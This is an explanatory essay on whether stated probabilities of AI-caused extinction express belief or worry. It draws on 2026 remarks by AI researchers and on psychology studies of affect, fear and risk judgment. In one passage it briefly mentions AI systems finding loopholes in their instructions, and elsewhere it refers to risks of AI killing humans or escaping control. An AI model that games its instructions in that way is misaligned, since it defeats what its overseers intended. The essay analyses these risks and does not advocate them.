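# Stated Probabilities of Catastrophe as Expressions of Worry

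## Two readings of a stated probability of catastrophe

A stated probability of catastrophe is the number a person gives when asked how likely a disaster is, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic, or artificial intelligence killing all humans. In discussions of AI, this number is nicknamed P(doom). According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the nickname began as an inside joke in online circles in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. A figure of 10% may reflect what the speaker expects, how worried the speaker is, or both, because people tend to judge risk partly by how they feel about it (psychologists call this the affect heuristic). News reports usually treat such numbers as forecasts.

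On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied the next day on the social network X. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the number was his own and not an official estimate by Anthropic, and he rated the danger from present models as low. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he added that he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest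 human minds, arising from systems that improve themselves.

The same day, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, whether he too saw a chance above 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Hinton said nobody knows how to estimate it, then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". He also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. The interviewer suggested the 10% figure, and accepting it is a weaker act than volunteering a number.

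When a speaker gives a 10% probability of human extinction within ten years, one reading is that the number is a credence, meaning her actual degree of belief. She thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket out of ten. On the other reading, she is expressing worry, a repeated and unpleasant concern about something that may happen, and she gives a percentage because the question called for one. A listener can multiply a credence by the number of lives at stake, compare it with other credences, or ask what evidence would change it, but none of this makes sense if the speaker only meant that she is frightened.

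Hinton's remarks fit both readings. He once said on CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are guessing wildly and giving their gut feeling, according to International Business Times. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", a remark repeated in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. This sounds like he is using the percentage as a warning. But in the same answer he compared the figure to a 10% chance that a bus will crash, a comparison that only works if the figure is meant literally.

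### Three routes to the same number

Suppose three people fill in a survey, and each of them writes 10%.

1. Anna has read the arguments about AI and come to think that the chance is about one in ten. Because she thinks so, she worries.
2. Ben was worried before he had any settled view; perhaps a news story frightened him. Once frightened, he finds the bad outcomes easier to picture and the reassuring arguments thinner, and he comes to believe that the chance is one in ten. He reports this belief sincerely.
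3. Carla is worried as well, but she has no real view of the odds, or would put them nearer 1% if she had to plan around them. The survey has no box for "this frightens me and somebody should do something". It has a box for a percentage, and she writes 10 because a 1 would look like a shrug.

Carla is engaging in response substitution, which means using the answer to one question to express an opinion that the survey did not ask for. She isn't necessarily lying, since she may take the question as an invitation to say how serious the matter is. But her 10% is purely expressive because she would not defend it as a forecast, so a listener cannot reliably infer from it what she expects.

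Ben's case differs from Carla's, though the two are easy to confuse. His number is a credence. He believes it and would plan on it, so it is false that he is only expressing a feeling. His figure can still mislead people who treat it as evidence about AI. If Ben, with the same information and a calmer temper, would have believed 3% instead of 10%, then worry has raised his odds from about 0.031 to 1 to about 0.111 to 1, a factor of roughly 3.6. An observation 3.6 times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not would have the same effect, but Ben has made no such observation. Anyone who moves toward Ben's number out of respect for his judgment unknowingly takes on part of that factor. Averaging his number with other people's does not help if the same news frightened them all.

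(Worry does not have to distort. A frightened person may look harder at the evidence and find something real. The trouble is that his number alone does not tell a listener whether he did.)

The routes can also combine in one person. Anna's belief makes her anxious, the anxiety affects how she takes in what she reads next, and a year later her 10% has become 20%, partly because of anxiety, as in Ben's case. Since all three people are worried and all three wrote 10%, we cannot tell their routes apart just from the fact that worried people give high numbers.

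Low figures can arise in the same ways, from calm, loyalty or irritation instead of worry. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called AI doom predictions "hurtful" in September 2026. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang has also insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, while objecting that Hinton's 10% is not scientific. Huang's "virtually no chance" is itself a stated probability, so Hinton's reply that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before counts against both men's figures.

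### Why nobody can score these forecasts

Scoring ordinary forecasts is a good way to separate what people believe from what they want to express. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster whose credence is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. So a person who cares about her score does best to state exactly what she believes, and Carla's 10 would worsen her expected score. Over hundreds of forecasts, Ben's overestimates would also show up in his record, because the events he puts at 10% would happen less than a tenth of the time.

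Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened. The forecast can be settled only if humanity survives, and then the best number to have given was 0, whatever the forecaster believed. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, they put the chance of survival at 90% and 99.9%, so surviving those ten years favours the second forecast by a factor of only about 1.1.

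Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a good record on other questions can't stand in for one on catastrophes. Skill at calling elections is no evidence of skill at foreseeing something unlike any past event, they write, and a forecaster's record barely reveals a tendency to overstate very rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. When the true probability is one in a million, the second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten thousand. Yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under logarithmic scoring (which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened), and on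 the order of a trillion under Brier scoring. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of questions whose true probability is below 1%, and by at most one percentage point, while luck affects the score on every question.

Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, much of the luck cancels out, and the number of questions needed falls to something like a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone will answer.

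Logarithmic scoring also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of her range. They add in a note that scoring rules assume a person has a single true belief, but people often have a range. Someone torn equally between "about one in a thousand" and "about one in five" would average about 10%, though neither estimate is 10%. A stated probability can therefore be high without expressing worry.

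Researchers have tried to get around the missing outcome with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. On extinction, though, if worry affects the other forecasters' numbers, the method rewards a forecaster for predicting that effect too.

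### The sceptical case and the reply to it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to support a probability: past cases, theory and personal judgment. Insurers use past cases, and astronomers can use theory as well. They extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, and physics gives a rough size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and practised forecasters tried to persuade each other. A high-end expert estimate (the 75th percentile) and a low-end forecaster estimate (the 25th) still differed at least a hundredfold, and the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation rather than models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude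 that the results mainly reflect how much the participants in each group "fret about AI". They also suspect that a high figure has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety, which would put some of those people on Carla's route.

The argument gives good reason to think the estimates are unreliable, but little reason to think they express worry. A person can guess the number of petrol stations in Peru with no method and no emotion, and the guess, though poor, will still be what she believes. Showing that estimates track worry requires measuring worry, which the essay doesn't do. It also considers only reasons why estimates might be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons they might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for legislators, but it doesn't help a reader who wants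 to know what somebody's 0.1% measures.

The reply to the sceptics is that a vague belief is still a belief. People hold views about one-off events all the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that such views can be expressed as probabilities. They object to governments acting on probabilities of catastrophe. If the belief exists, a number conveys it better than "worried" does. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, another long-standing AI safety researcher, spoke in September 2026 of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, which might mean 1% or 40%. Hubinger's figure comes with an event (all humans dead), a deadline (a decade) and a floor (10%), so Huang can flatly disagree with it.

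Listeners can indeed take a number to mean more than the speaker intended, or something different. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she offered her 15% as a sign of optimism about technology, which bewildered experts. The reply also holds only for people who hold a belief that matches their number. "Worried" would have been a clearer answer from Carla, because her percentage makes an expression of worry look like a report of belief.

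Cosmos Institute's essay takes the objection further, arguing that a subjective probability describes the speaker's state of mind and not the world, and that no outcome could show a P(doom) of 30% to be wrong. Even if that is right, a speaker can still misstate what they expect. Carla does so when she says 10%, and her other answers and her conduct can show this before any catastrophe happens.

Researchers can test whether a person's figure behaves like a credence or follows a feeling by asking about worry separately, rewording the question, changing the size or date of the disaster, comparing people, or looking at what they do. These tests cannot show how likely the catastrophe is, and a figure that fails all of them may still happen to be close to the truth.

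## How feelings enter judgments of risk

Ben, one of the three imaginary people who wrote 10%, came to believe that number partly because something had frightened him. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested whether feelings influence judgments of risk by changing how people feel and then asking them how large some danger is. They call the good or bad feeling that a thing or idea calls up *affect*. Integral affect comes from the thing a person is judging, such as dread of nuclear power when they judge how risky it is. Incidental affect comes from something unrelated, such as a quarrel at breakfast.

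Experiments are easier to interpret when they use incidental affect, meaning feelings unrelated to the risk being judged. If people who have just quarrelled call reactors more dangerous, the feeling has distorted their judgment, because a quarrel has no bearing on reactor safety. But whatever makes a person dread reactors may also be a good reason to think them dangerous.

### A sad story and unrelated deaths

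In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave students short newspaper stories and then asked them to estimate how often people die of various causes. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reports that students who read sad stories gave higher estimates for a variety of causes, such as floods and disease, than those who read happy ones.

The estimates rose even for causes that had nothing to do with the story. The simplest explanation is that the story lowered readers' mood and they took the mood as a sign of how dangerous the world is. Memory could explain why a report of a fatal fire raised the estimate for fires, since fires would come to mind more easily. Readers might also have taken the report as news about how common fires are. But neither would explain a higher estimate for floods. Ben would make the same mistake if reading about an earthquake led him to give a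 higher probability of AI catastrophe an hour later.

Surveys may be able to correct for the influence of feelings. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that a feeling loses some or all of its influence once people attribute it to something irrelevant, though Loewenstein and colleagues, who report this finding, also cite later work that casts doubt on it. A survey could ask half its respondents about their day before asking about extinction, then compare the two halves' answers.

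### Liking a technology and judging its risk

Integral affect needs a different kind of experiment, and a puzzle led the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues to one. People rarely put up with a technology that is both dangerous and useless, so among the technologies in use, risk and benefit tend to go together. Yet people tend to rate riskier technologies as less beneficial. They see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as risky and not very beneficial. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that this inverse relationship depended on how favourably a person regarded the activity in general.

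Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall feeling about it. They judge things they like to be safe and useful, and things they dislike to be dangerous and useless. This shortcut, called the affect heuristic, takes less effort than weighing pros and cons.

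A rival explanation was that people may reason carefully and report risk net of benefit, so that something very useful seems hardly risky. Finucane and colleagues argued that careful reasoning takes time, so hurrying people should weaken the inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings if it comes from reasoning and strengthen it if it comes from feeling. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Some students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit.

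Within each student's own ratings, the average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, excluding two extreme items (cigarettes and solar power). With so few students, this difference was only borderline significant. The gap was wider when the researchers compared students with each other on one item at a time, with an average correlation of −0.37 under pressure and −0.12 without it. Time pressure does seem to matter, though how much is uncertain. If it does, an answer on live television should reflect feeling more than one that the same person works out over a week.

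Their other experiment bears more directly on stated probabilities. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read short texts about these technologies, all describing only high risk, only low risk, only high benefit or only low benefit, and rated everything again. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity that needs no foreign oil. It left out accidents and waste, so it gave readers no information about how often reactors fail.

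When a text described only a technology's risk or only its benefit, ratings of the other tended to change too. After the low-risk text, the average judged risk of nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its judged benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. The high-benefit texts lowered judged risk for all three technologies. Individual ratings were less consistent than the averages. The texts shifted the attribute they described in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other attribute moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

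Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British, using the same texts and a stricter analysis. Most of the original findings replicated. High-risk texts lowered judged benefit by about 1.0 point on the ten-point scale, low-risk texts raised it by about 0.7, and high-benefit texts lowered judged risk by about 0.6. Low-benefit texts did not raise judged risk, even though they convinced readers that the benefits were small.

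These results give stronger support to the idea that praising a technology makes it seem safer than to the idea that playing down its benefits makes it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that readers of the low-benefit texts may have drawn on their knowledge of the world, where useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. If praise has the same effect for AI, a person who reads that AI will bring cures for cancer may lower her probability of extinction without having read any argument about safety.

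They also warn that neither experiment shows that feelings produced the effect. Nobody measured whether people's feelings changed after they read the text and before they gave their ratings. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". They may also infer, without any feeling, that nobody would rely so heavily on something unsafe. In a separate experiment with 143 people, described by Newswise, Efendic found that risk judgments were more strongly related to how many occurrences of a risk people could recall than to affect. Recalling more occurrences also changed how people felt, so the two influences are hard to separate.

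### When feeling and judgment come apart

George Loewenstein and his colleagues observed that people often feel one thing about a risk and believe another. Many people with phobias know they have little to fear. Others dread plane crashes, which they know are highly unlikely, but feel calm in cars. Their risk-as-feelings hypothesis is that emotional reactions to a danger can differ from judgments of its likelihood, and that when they do, the emotion often drives behaviour.

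Feelings and judgments diverge because they respond to different things. Vividness, nearness in time and personal experience strongly affect fear but have less effect on considered judgment. Changes in probability affect judgment but have little effect on fear. Seymour Epstein and Veronika Denes-Raj observed this conflict in a 1994 experiment, which Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) describe in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*. People could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They could have stated the correct probabilities, and they said they knew the odds were worse, but they felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

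The taxi study that Loewenstein and colleagues ran for their paper gives weaker support to the claim about behaviour. They asked 115 students to imagine riding in a taxi with a drunk driver, and to say how worried they and the average student would be and whether each would get out. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16, and they thought themselves more likely to get out. The driver was equally drunk in both cases, so a different estimate of the danger seems unlikely to explain these differences. But students may just like to think of themselves as more sensible than their classmates.

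Now take somebody who is very worried about AI and gives a probability. The affect heuristic and the risk-as-feelings hypothesis lead to different expectations about her number, and a little algebra makes the difference plain. Let E be the log odds of catastrophe that she would believe if she had the same information and felt calm, let W be how worried she is, and let b be how strongly worry moves her belief. Then

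log odds she believes = E + bW

If she uses the affect heuristic, b is positive, and her number rises with her worry even when her evidence stays the same. Worry raised Ben's number from 3% to 10%, so for him bW is the natural logarithm of 3.6, or about 1.3. Under risk as feelings, b may be zero while W is large. She lies awake, signs petitions and perhaps changes career, but still answers 1% because she thinks that is the probability.

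Suppose a vivid film about rogue machines frightens someone without telling her anything new. If she judges risk by feeling, as the affect heuristic holds, her probability of catastrophe should go up. If her judgment is separate from her feelings, she should worry more but give the same probability. Now suppose a convincing argument shows her that the danger is half what she thought, but leaves the images in her mind just as frightening. If she judges by feeling, her probability should hardly change. Otherwise it should halve while she goes on worrying.

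Risk as feelings can also explain why Carla's worry did not match her belief, but not why she wrote 10 when she believed the probability was near 1%. That requires response substitution as well. If worry never altered belief, nobody would be in Ben's position, and a worried person's 10% would have to come either from the arguments, as Anna's did, or from response substitution, as Carla's did.

The two accounts overlap, because Loewenstein and colleagues accept that feelings also influence judgments and cite Johnson and Tversky's experiment as evidence. A finding that worry raises people's probability estimates would therefore fit both accounts, but a finding that a frightening film leaves those estimates unchanged would count against the affect heuristic, at least for that kind of judgment. The terms are also easy to confuse, since Slovic and Peters (2006), in *Risk Perception and Affect*,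 use "risk as feelings" for quick intuitive reactions to danger and describe reliance on these reactions as the affect heuristic.

### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that they affect judgments of risk in opposite ways. On their account, a frightened person sees events as uncertain and outside her control, while an angry person is sure who caused them and thinks somebody could have prevented them. People carry this outlook into their next judgment, even about something else, so frightened people should see more risk and angry people less. In 2000 Lerner and Keltner found, as predicted, that fearful people judged risks more pessimistically and made more cautious choices.

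After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and her colleagues tested whether their laboratory findings held outside the laboratory. In their account, quoted in *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008), their laboratory participants had no strong feelings about the issues, whereas Americans that autumn had strong feelings about terrorism and a great deal of information. The researchers chose television coverage of the attacks that had frightened pilot viewers and other coverage that had angered them, and showed the clips to a national sample.

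Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) studied 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Fear led people to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, and anger had the opposite effect. This was true both of emotions the researchers induced and of those people already had. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) adds that angry people favoured tougher policies than frightened people did, so people could give low estimates of the danger without being indifferent to it.

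Both parts of this evidence have a weakness. The two sets of clips differed in content as well as mood, and a clip may frighten people by showing them a threat they had not considered, in which case a higher estimate would be ordinary learning. In the evidence on emotions people already had, those who expected more attacks had good reason to be afraid, so belief may have come before fear. But the weaknesses are different and the results agree, which makes it harder to explain away both results.

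The questions in the terrorism survey were also closer to a P(doom) question than ratings of food preservatives are. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports the probabilities that the sample, in November 2001, gave to five terrorism-related events and three routine risks, such as violent crime, over the next 12 months. People who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center differed from the rest on the terrorism questions but not on the routine ones. A general gloom like that of Johnson and Tversky's readers would have affected the answers about violent crime as well. Where a person lives is also relevant evidence about terrorism, so these answers seem to contain some real judgment. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed a national sample to late 2002 and found that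 people's estimates had changed in line with the experiences they reported.

If the pattern carries over to AI, a person who is angry at AI companies should tend to give a lower probability of extinction than an equally well-informed person who is afraid of what the companies are building. A question about how "concerned" people are would group them together and might find almost no connection between feeling and probability, because their opposite effects would cancel out. Researchers who want to know whether emotion affects these probabilities need to ask about fear and anger separately.

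### Arousal mistaken for likelihood

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, argues that when people have a stake in an outcome, they mistake the arousal they feel when thinking about it for a sense that it is likely. In his studies, people judged both desirable and undesirable events to be more likely than similar neutral ones. The first of the four studies found that arousal raised judgments of likelihood, and the second traced the effect to people misreading the arousal that came from having a stake. The third found the same mistake for events people wanted and events they dreaded, and the fourth found both optimism and pessimism among soccer fans.

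Vosgerau's account conflicts with a simple reading of the affect heuristic, which implies that a person who loves AI will think disaster less likely. In his account, she has a lot at stake, so thinking about disaster agitates her and makes it seem likelier. He holds that the effect depends on whether people focus on success or on failure. A question about the chance that AI kills everyone points them towards failure.

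Researchers could test whether arousal inflates stated probabilities by asking half of a sample for the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2036, and the other half for the chance that it does not. Since one of the two must happen, the average answers should add up to about 100%. If arousal inflates the probability of whatever outcome people have in mind, the total should be higher. A total above 100% would not show which half had overestimated, but it would show that the wording of the questions had introduced something other than belief into the answers.

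### Whether "affect" means feeling

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that "affect" in this research often means attitude. An attitude is an evaluation, such as the view that nuclear power is bad, and a person can hold it without feeling much. Unsurprisingly, people who oppose nuclear power also call it risky. This is not evidence that fear has distorted their judgment, since they may oppose it because they think it is risky.

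The measurements give Sjöberg a good deal of support. Alhakami and Slovic had people rate activities on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful. Finucane and colleagues write in a footnote that affect can be a feeling state or a good or bad quality that people attach to a thing, and that they are concerned with both. Slovic and colleagues call affect a "faint whisper of emotion" and distinguish it from visceral fear. None of this is worry, and Sjöberg's own studies found only modest correlations between worry and perceived risk.

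So the experiments on risk and benefit are weaker evidence about worry than their name suggests, because they may show only that people keep their opinions of a technology consistent. This objection applies much less to Johnson and Tversky, whose sad stories can hardly have changed anyone's attitude to floods. It also applies little to the work on fear and anger, since both groups in the terrorism study presumably had the same low opinion of terrorists.

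Another reply accepts that feelings are involved but denies that this is a fault. Slovic and colleagues argue that nobody can reason well about risk without feelings to guide them. They draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose best-known evidence comes from a card game he ran with colleagues. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that the decks lost money overall, and the other two paid only $50. Healthy players learned to be wary, and their skin showed a stress response just before they drew from a dangerous deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, but showed no such response. They went back to the bad decks sooner and often went bankrupt.

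In this game, the players' feelings summed up what they had learned from their losses. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the result depends on the design, because if the frightening decks had been the profitable ones, the patients would have done better than the healthy players. A feeling can be informative if experience has corrected it, but nobody has experienced human extinction. Someone who has spent years watching AI systems find loopholes in their instructions may feel an unease that sums up real observations, and ignoring it would discard evidence. Someone else may have got the same unease from films. Both may write 10%, and a listener cannot tell from the strength of the feeling where it came from.

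### From rating scales to the odds of extinction

Most experiments on the affect heuristic used ratings of how risky something is rather than probabilities. A rating can rise because harm seems likelier or because it seems worse. The steps on the scale also don't correspond to fixed changes in probability. When praise for a technology lowers its judged risk by 0.6 of a point out of ten, we can't tell whether readers' odds of an accident fell by a tenth or by a factor of a hundred. The result gives the sign of b in the equation above but not its size.

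The hazards were also familiar. Johnson and Tversky asked for numbers, but about things that kill people every year. The terrorism survey comes closest to P(doom) because it asked for probabilities of unusual events, but the attacks had happened only two months before, and most people had seen them on television. Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI concern something that has never happened, and they often cover decades.

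Feelings may matter more when people judge the risk of extinction, because few subjects are less familiar. Finucane and colleagues expected people to rely on affect when a judgment is complex, and Yoav Ganzach found something similar in finance. Analysts who judged unfamiliar stocks seemed to rely on a general attitude, so they rated a good stock as both safe and profitable. For stocks they knew, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, as textbooks teach.

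Many people who publish a P(doom), however, have thought about the question for years and may have an explicit argument for their figure, whereas the students had 5.2 seconds to respond. An argument can still begin from a feeling, as Ben's did, and long thought may only strengthen the feeling. The experiments covered minutes, so they cannot show whether years of reflection remove a feeling's influence or entrench it.

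Ben's factor of 3.6 was invented, and this research doesn't include a measured value. To measure it, researchers would have to change how people feel about AI without changing what they know, and then ask them for a probability of extinction.

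## Asking about worry and probability separately

The simplest way to check whether a stated probability is just an expression of worry is to ask the same people about both. If a figure such as 10% only restates how frightened somebody is, answers to "How worried are you?" should predict answers to "How likely is it?" almost perfectly. If equally worried people often give different probabilities, those probabilities depend at least partly on something other than worry. A strong correlation would be much less conclusive than a weak one, because people who think a disaster is likely have good reason to worry about it.

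Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, pointed out that researchers sometimes measured perceived risk by asking people to rate a risk and sometimes by asking how worried they were, as if the two questions were interchangeable. He thought that rating a risk calls for a more intellectual judgment, while worry is an emotional reaction. In his data, perceived risk correlated only weakly with both people's general tendency to worry and their worry about the hazard they had rated.

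He also sorted his respondents into clusters and found groups in which worry and perceived risk behaved differently. A correlation for a whole sample can hide such groups. If half the respondents judge risk entirely by how worried they feel and the other half judge the two separately, the overall correlation will be moderate and won't fit either group.

### Three kinds of risk judgment

Sjöberg's respondents rated risks rather than giving probabilities. In 2016 Rebecca Ferrer, William Klein and their colleagues published a questionnaire that asks for a probability as a percentage. It is based on TRIRISK, a three-part model of perceived risk. *Deliberative* judgments are reasoned estimates of likelihood, *affective* ones are feelings such as worry and fear, and *experiential* ones are gut-level impressions of being vulnerable. Six questions measure each part. For cancer, people give the probability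 that they will develop it, from 0 to 100%, and say how worried they are about developing it and how easily they can imagine themselves with it.

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many separate things questions about worry and probability measure. They assume that each answer equals a hidden quantity, called a factor, times a number called a loading, plus noise. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in people's answers that the factor explains. Researchers then compare how well models with one, two or three factors reproduce the observed correlations among the answers.

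Ferrer's team found that three factors fitted Americans' answers about cancer, heart disease and diabetes better than one or two did. *Assessment tools for disease risk perception in chronic patients*, a review, notes that the factors were less clearly separated for cancer and diabetes than for heart disease. People who had been diagnosed with cancer distinguished the three factors more sharply than others did. If this is because they were more familiar with the danger, the factors may be especially hard to tell apart in answers about extinction.

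Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, asked 94 people about 32 threats, from nosebleeds to heart attacks, with separate questions about likelihood, fear and felt vulnerability. Likelihood and fear correlated at only 0.29. Felt vulnerability correlated at 0.66 with likelihood and 0.44 with fear. People tended to fear threats more when they considered them physically severe (0.39), but thought those threats slightly less likely (−0.12).

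Part of that low 0.29 comes from comparing different threats. Nosebleeds are likely but not frightening, and heart attacks are frightening but unlikely, which lowers the correlation even if more frightened people give higher likelihoods for each threat. A survey about AI extinction would compare many people on one threat. Ferrer and colleagues did this in a check on 116 people. For six threats taken one at a time, with the questions asked twice, the correlation between likelihood and fear ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 and averaged about 0.39.

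Noise also lowers correlations. When those 116 people answered again two weeks later, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.71 for likelihood and 0.66 for fear. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these figures:

0.39 / √(0.71 × 0.66) ≈ 0.57

The corrected correlation between likelihood and fear is 0.57, whereas it would be close to 1 if both measured the same thing. They share about a third of their variation, which is a lot of overlap but leaves most of the differences between people's likelihood answers unexplained by their fear.

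### Where the parts failed to separate

Two teams have since given all 18 questions to new samples. *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception and links with intention* (Riedinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) used answers from 1,018 people in Britain. *Exploring the psychometric properties of a tripartite model of risk perception (TRIRISK)* (Diaz, Schneller and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 704 people in New York State about cancer and respiratory illness. The table gives each model's comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers generally want at least 0.90, and many want 0.95.

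| Number of factors | Britain, cancer | New York, cancer | New York, respiratory illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Three | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The three-factor model fitted poorly for cancer in both places, but the one-factor model always fitted worst, and most of the improvement came from moving from one factor to two. In Britain, the two-factor model separated the deliberative questions from all the others, and adding a separate factor for the gut-level questions barely improved the fit. These results cast doubt on the gut-level factor but still support the distinction between likelihood and worry.

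Diaz and colleagues raised the fit of their cancer model to 0.95 by letting eight pairs of questions correlate for reasons outside the three factors, such as similar wording. The improvement proves little about the three factors, because a one-factor model can also fit well when enough pairs are allowed to correlate. When Riedinger and colleagues allowed 74 such pairs, their one-factor model reached 0.99, better than the 0.97 of their three-part model with 26.

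The British team then derived the groupings from the data. Questions about likelihood, percentage and comparison with the average person formed a numerical group, and questions about one's own habits ("the way I look after my health") formed another. The worry questions formed a third, together with some of the gut-level ones. "How concerned are you?", which Ferrer's team had classed as gut-level, correlated above 0.8 with the worry questions. In New York it stayed with the gut-level questions, but those fit together poorly as a group.

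The British one-factor model also gives a rough idea of how strongly stated percentages reflect worry. The factor measured feeling almost exclusively, with an average loading of 0.92 on the six affective questions. The percentage question loaded on it at 0.35, so feeling accounted for about 12% of the variation in people's percentages. The respondents were estimating their own cancer risk, about which most of them had some real information.

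### Kahan's case for a single attitude

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies public conflicts over science, would expect much less from asking separate questions. His standard item asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how much risk something poses to human health, safety or prosperity. In a 2011 post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, he reported that ratings for climate change correlated between 0.75 and 0.87 with answers to more specific questions about whether temperatures are rising, whether humans are responsible, and whether bad consequences will follow if nobody acts. Together the items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, and 0.70 usually counts as good.

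Kahan concluded that all these answers are noisy signs of one underlying disposition, close to an emotional "yay" or "boo". He wrote that anyone who reads meaning into small differences between the answers is "likely just parsing noise". Researchers who can ask several questions should average the answers, and those who can't may use any one of the questions.

The affect heuristic explains why beliefs about a danger follow feelings about it. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2016), by Kahan and colleagues, proposes that those feelings often come from the values of a person's social group. To test this, the researchers gave a general sample of Americans information about the Zika virus. People with different cultural values formed opposed feelings about Zika when the material tied it to global warming, and the two sides swapped when comparable material tied it to illegal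 immigration.

Kahan argues that the actual values on such scales mean little, and calls it "goofy" to puzzle over why an average is 5.7 and not 7.1. In his view, researchers can use the scales only to compare people or groups. If P(doom) percentages work the same way, a person who says 10% is more alarmed than a person who says 1%, but nobody should use either figure in a calculation. A separate question about worry would then only measure the same alarm again.

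His climate evidence is weaker support for this than it looks. The specific questions are logically connected, since somebody who denies that the planet is warming can hardly blame humans for the warming, so people's answers would agree closely even if they had no feelings about climate change. None of the questions was about how worried people were, and none called for a probability.

A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that a set of questions measures one thing, because alpha rises as questions are added. If six worry questions and six probability questions correlate at 0.8 within each set and only 0.3 across the sets, alpha for all twelve is 0.93. The full TRIRISK scale, designed to measure three things, also has an alpha of 0.93.

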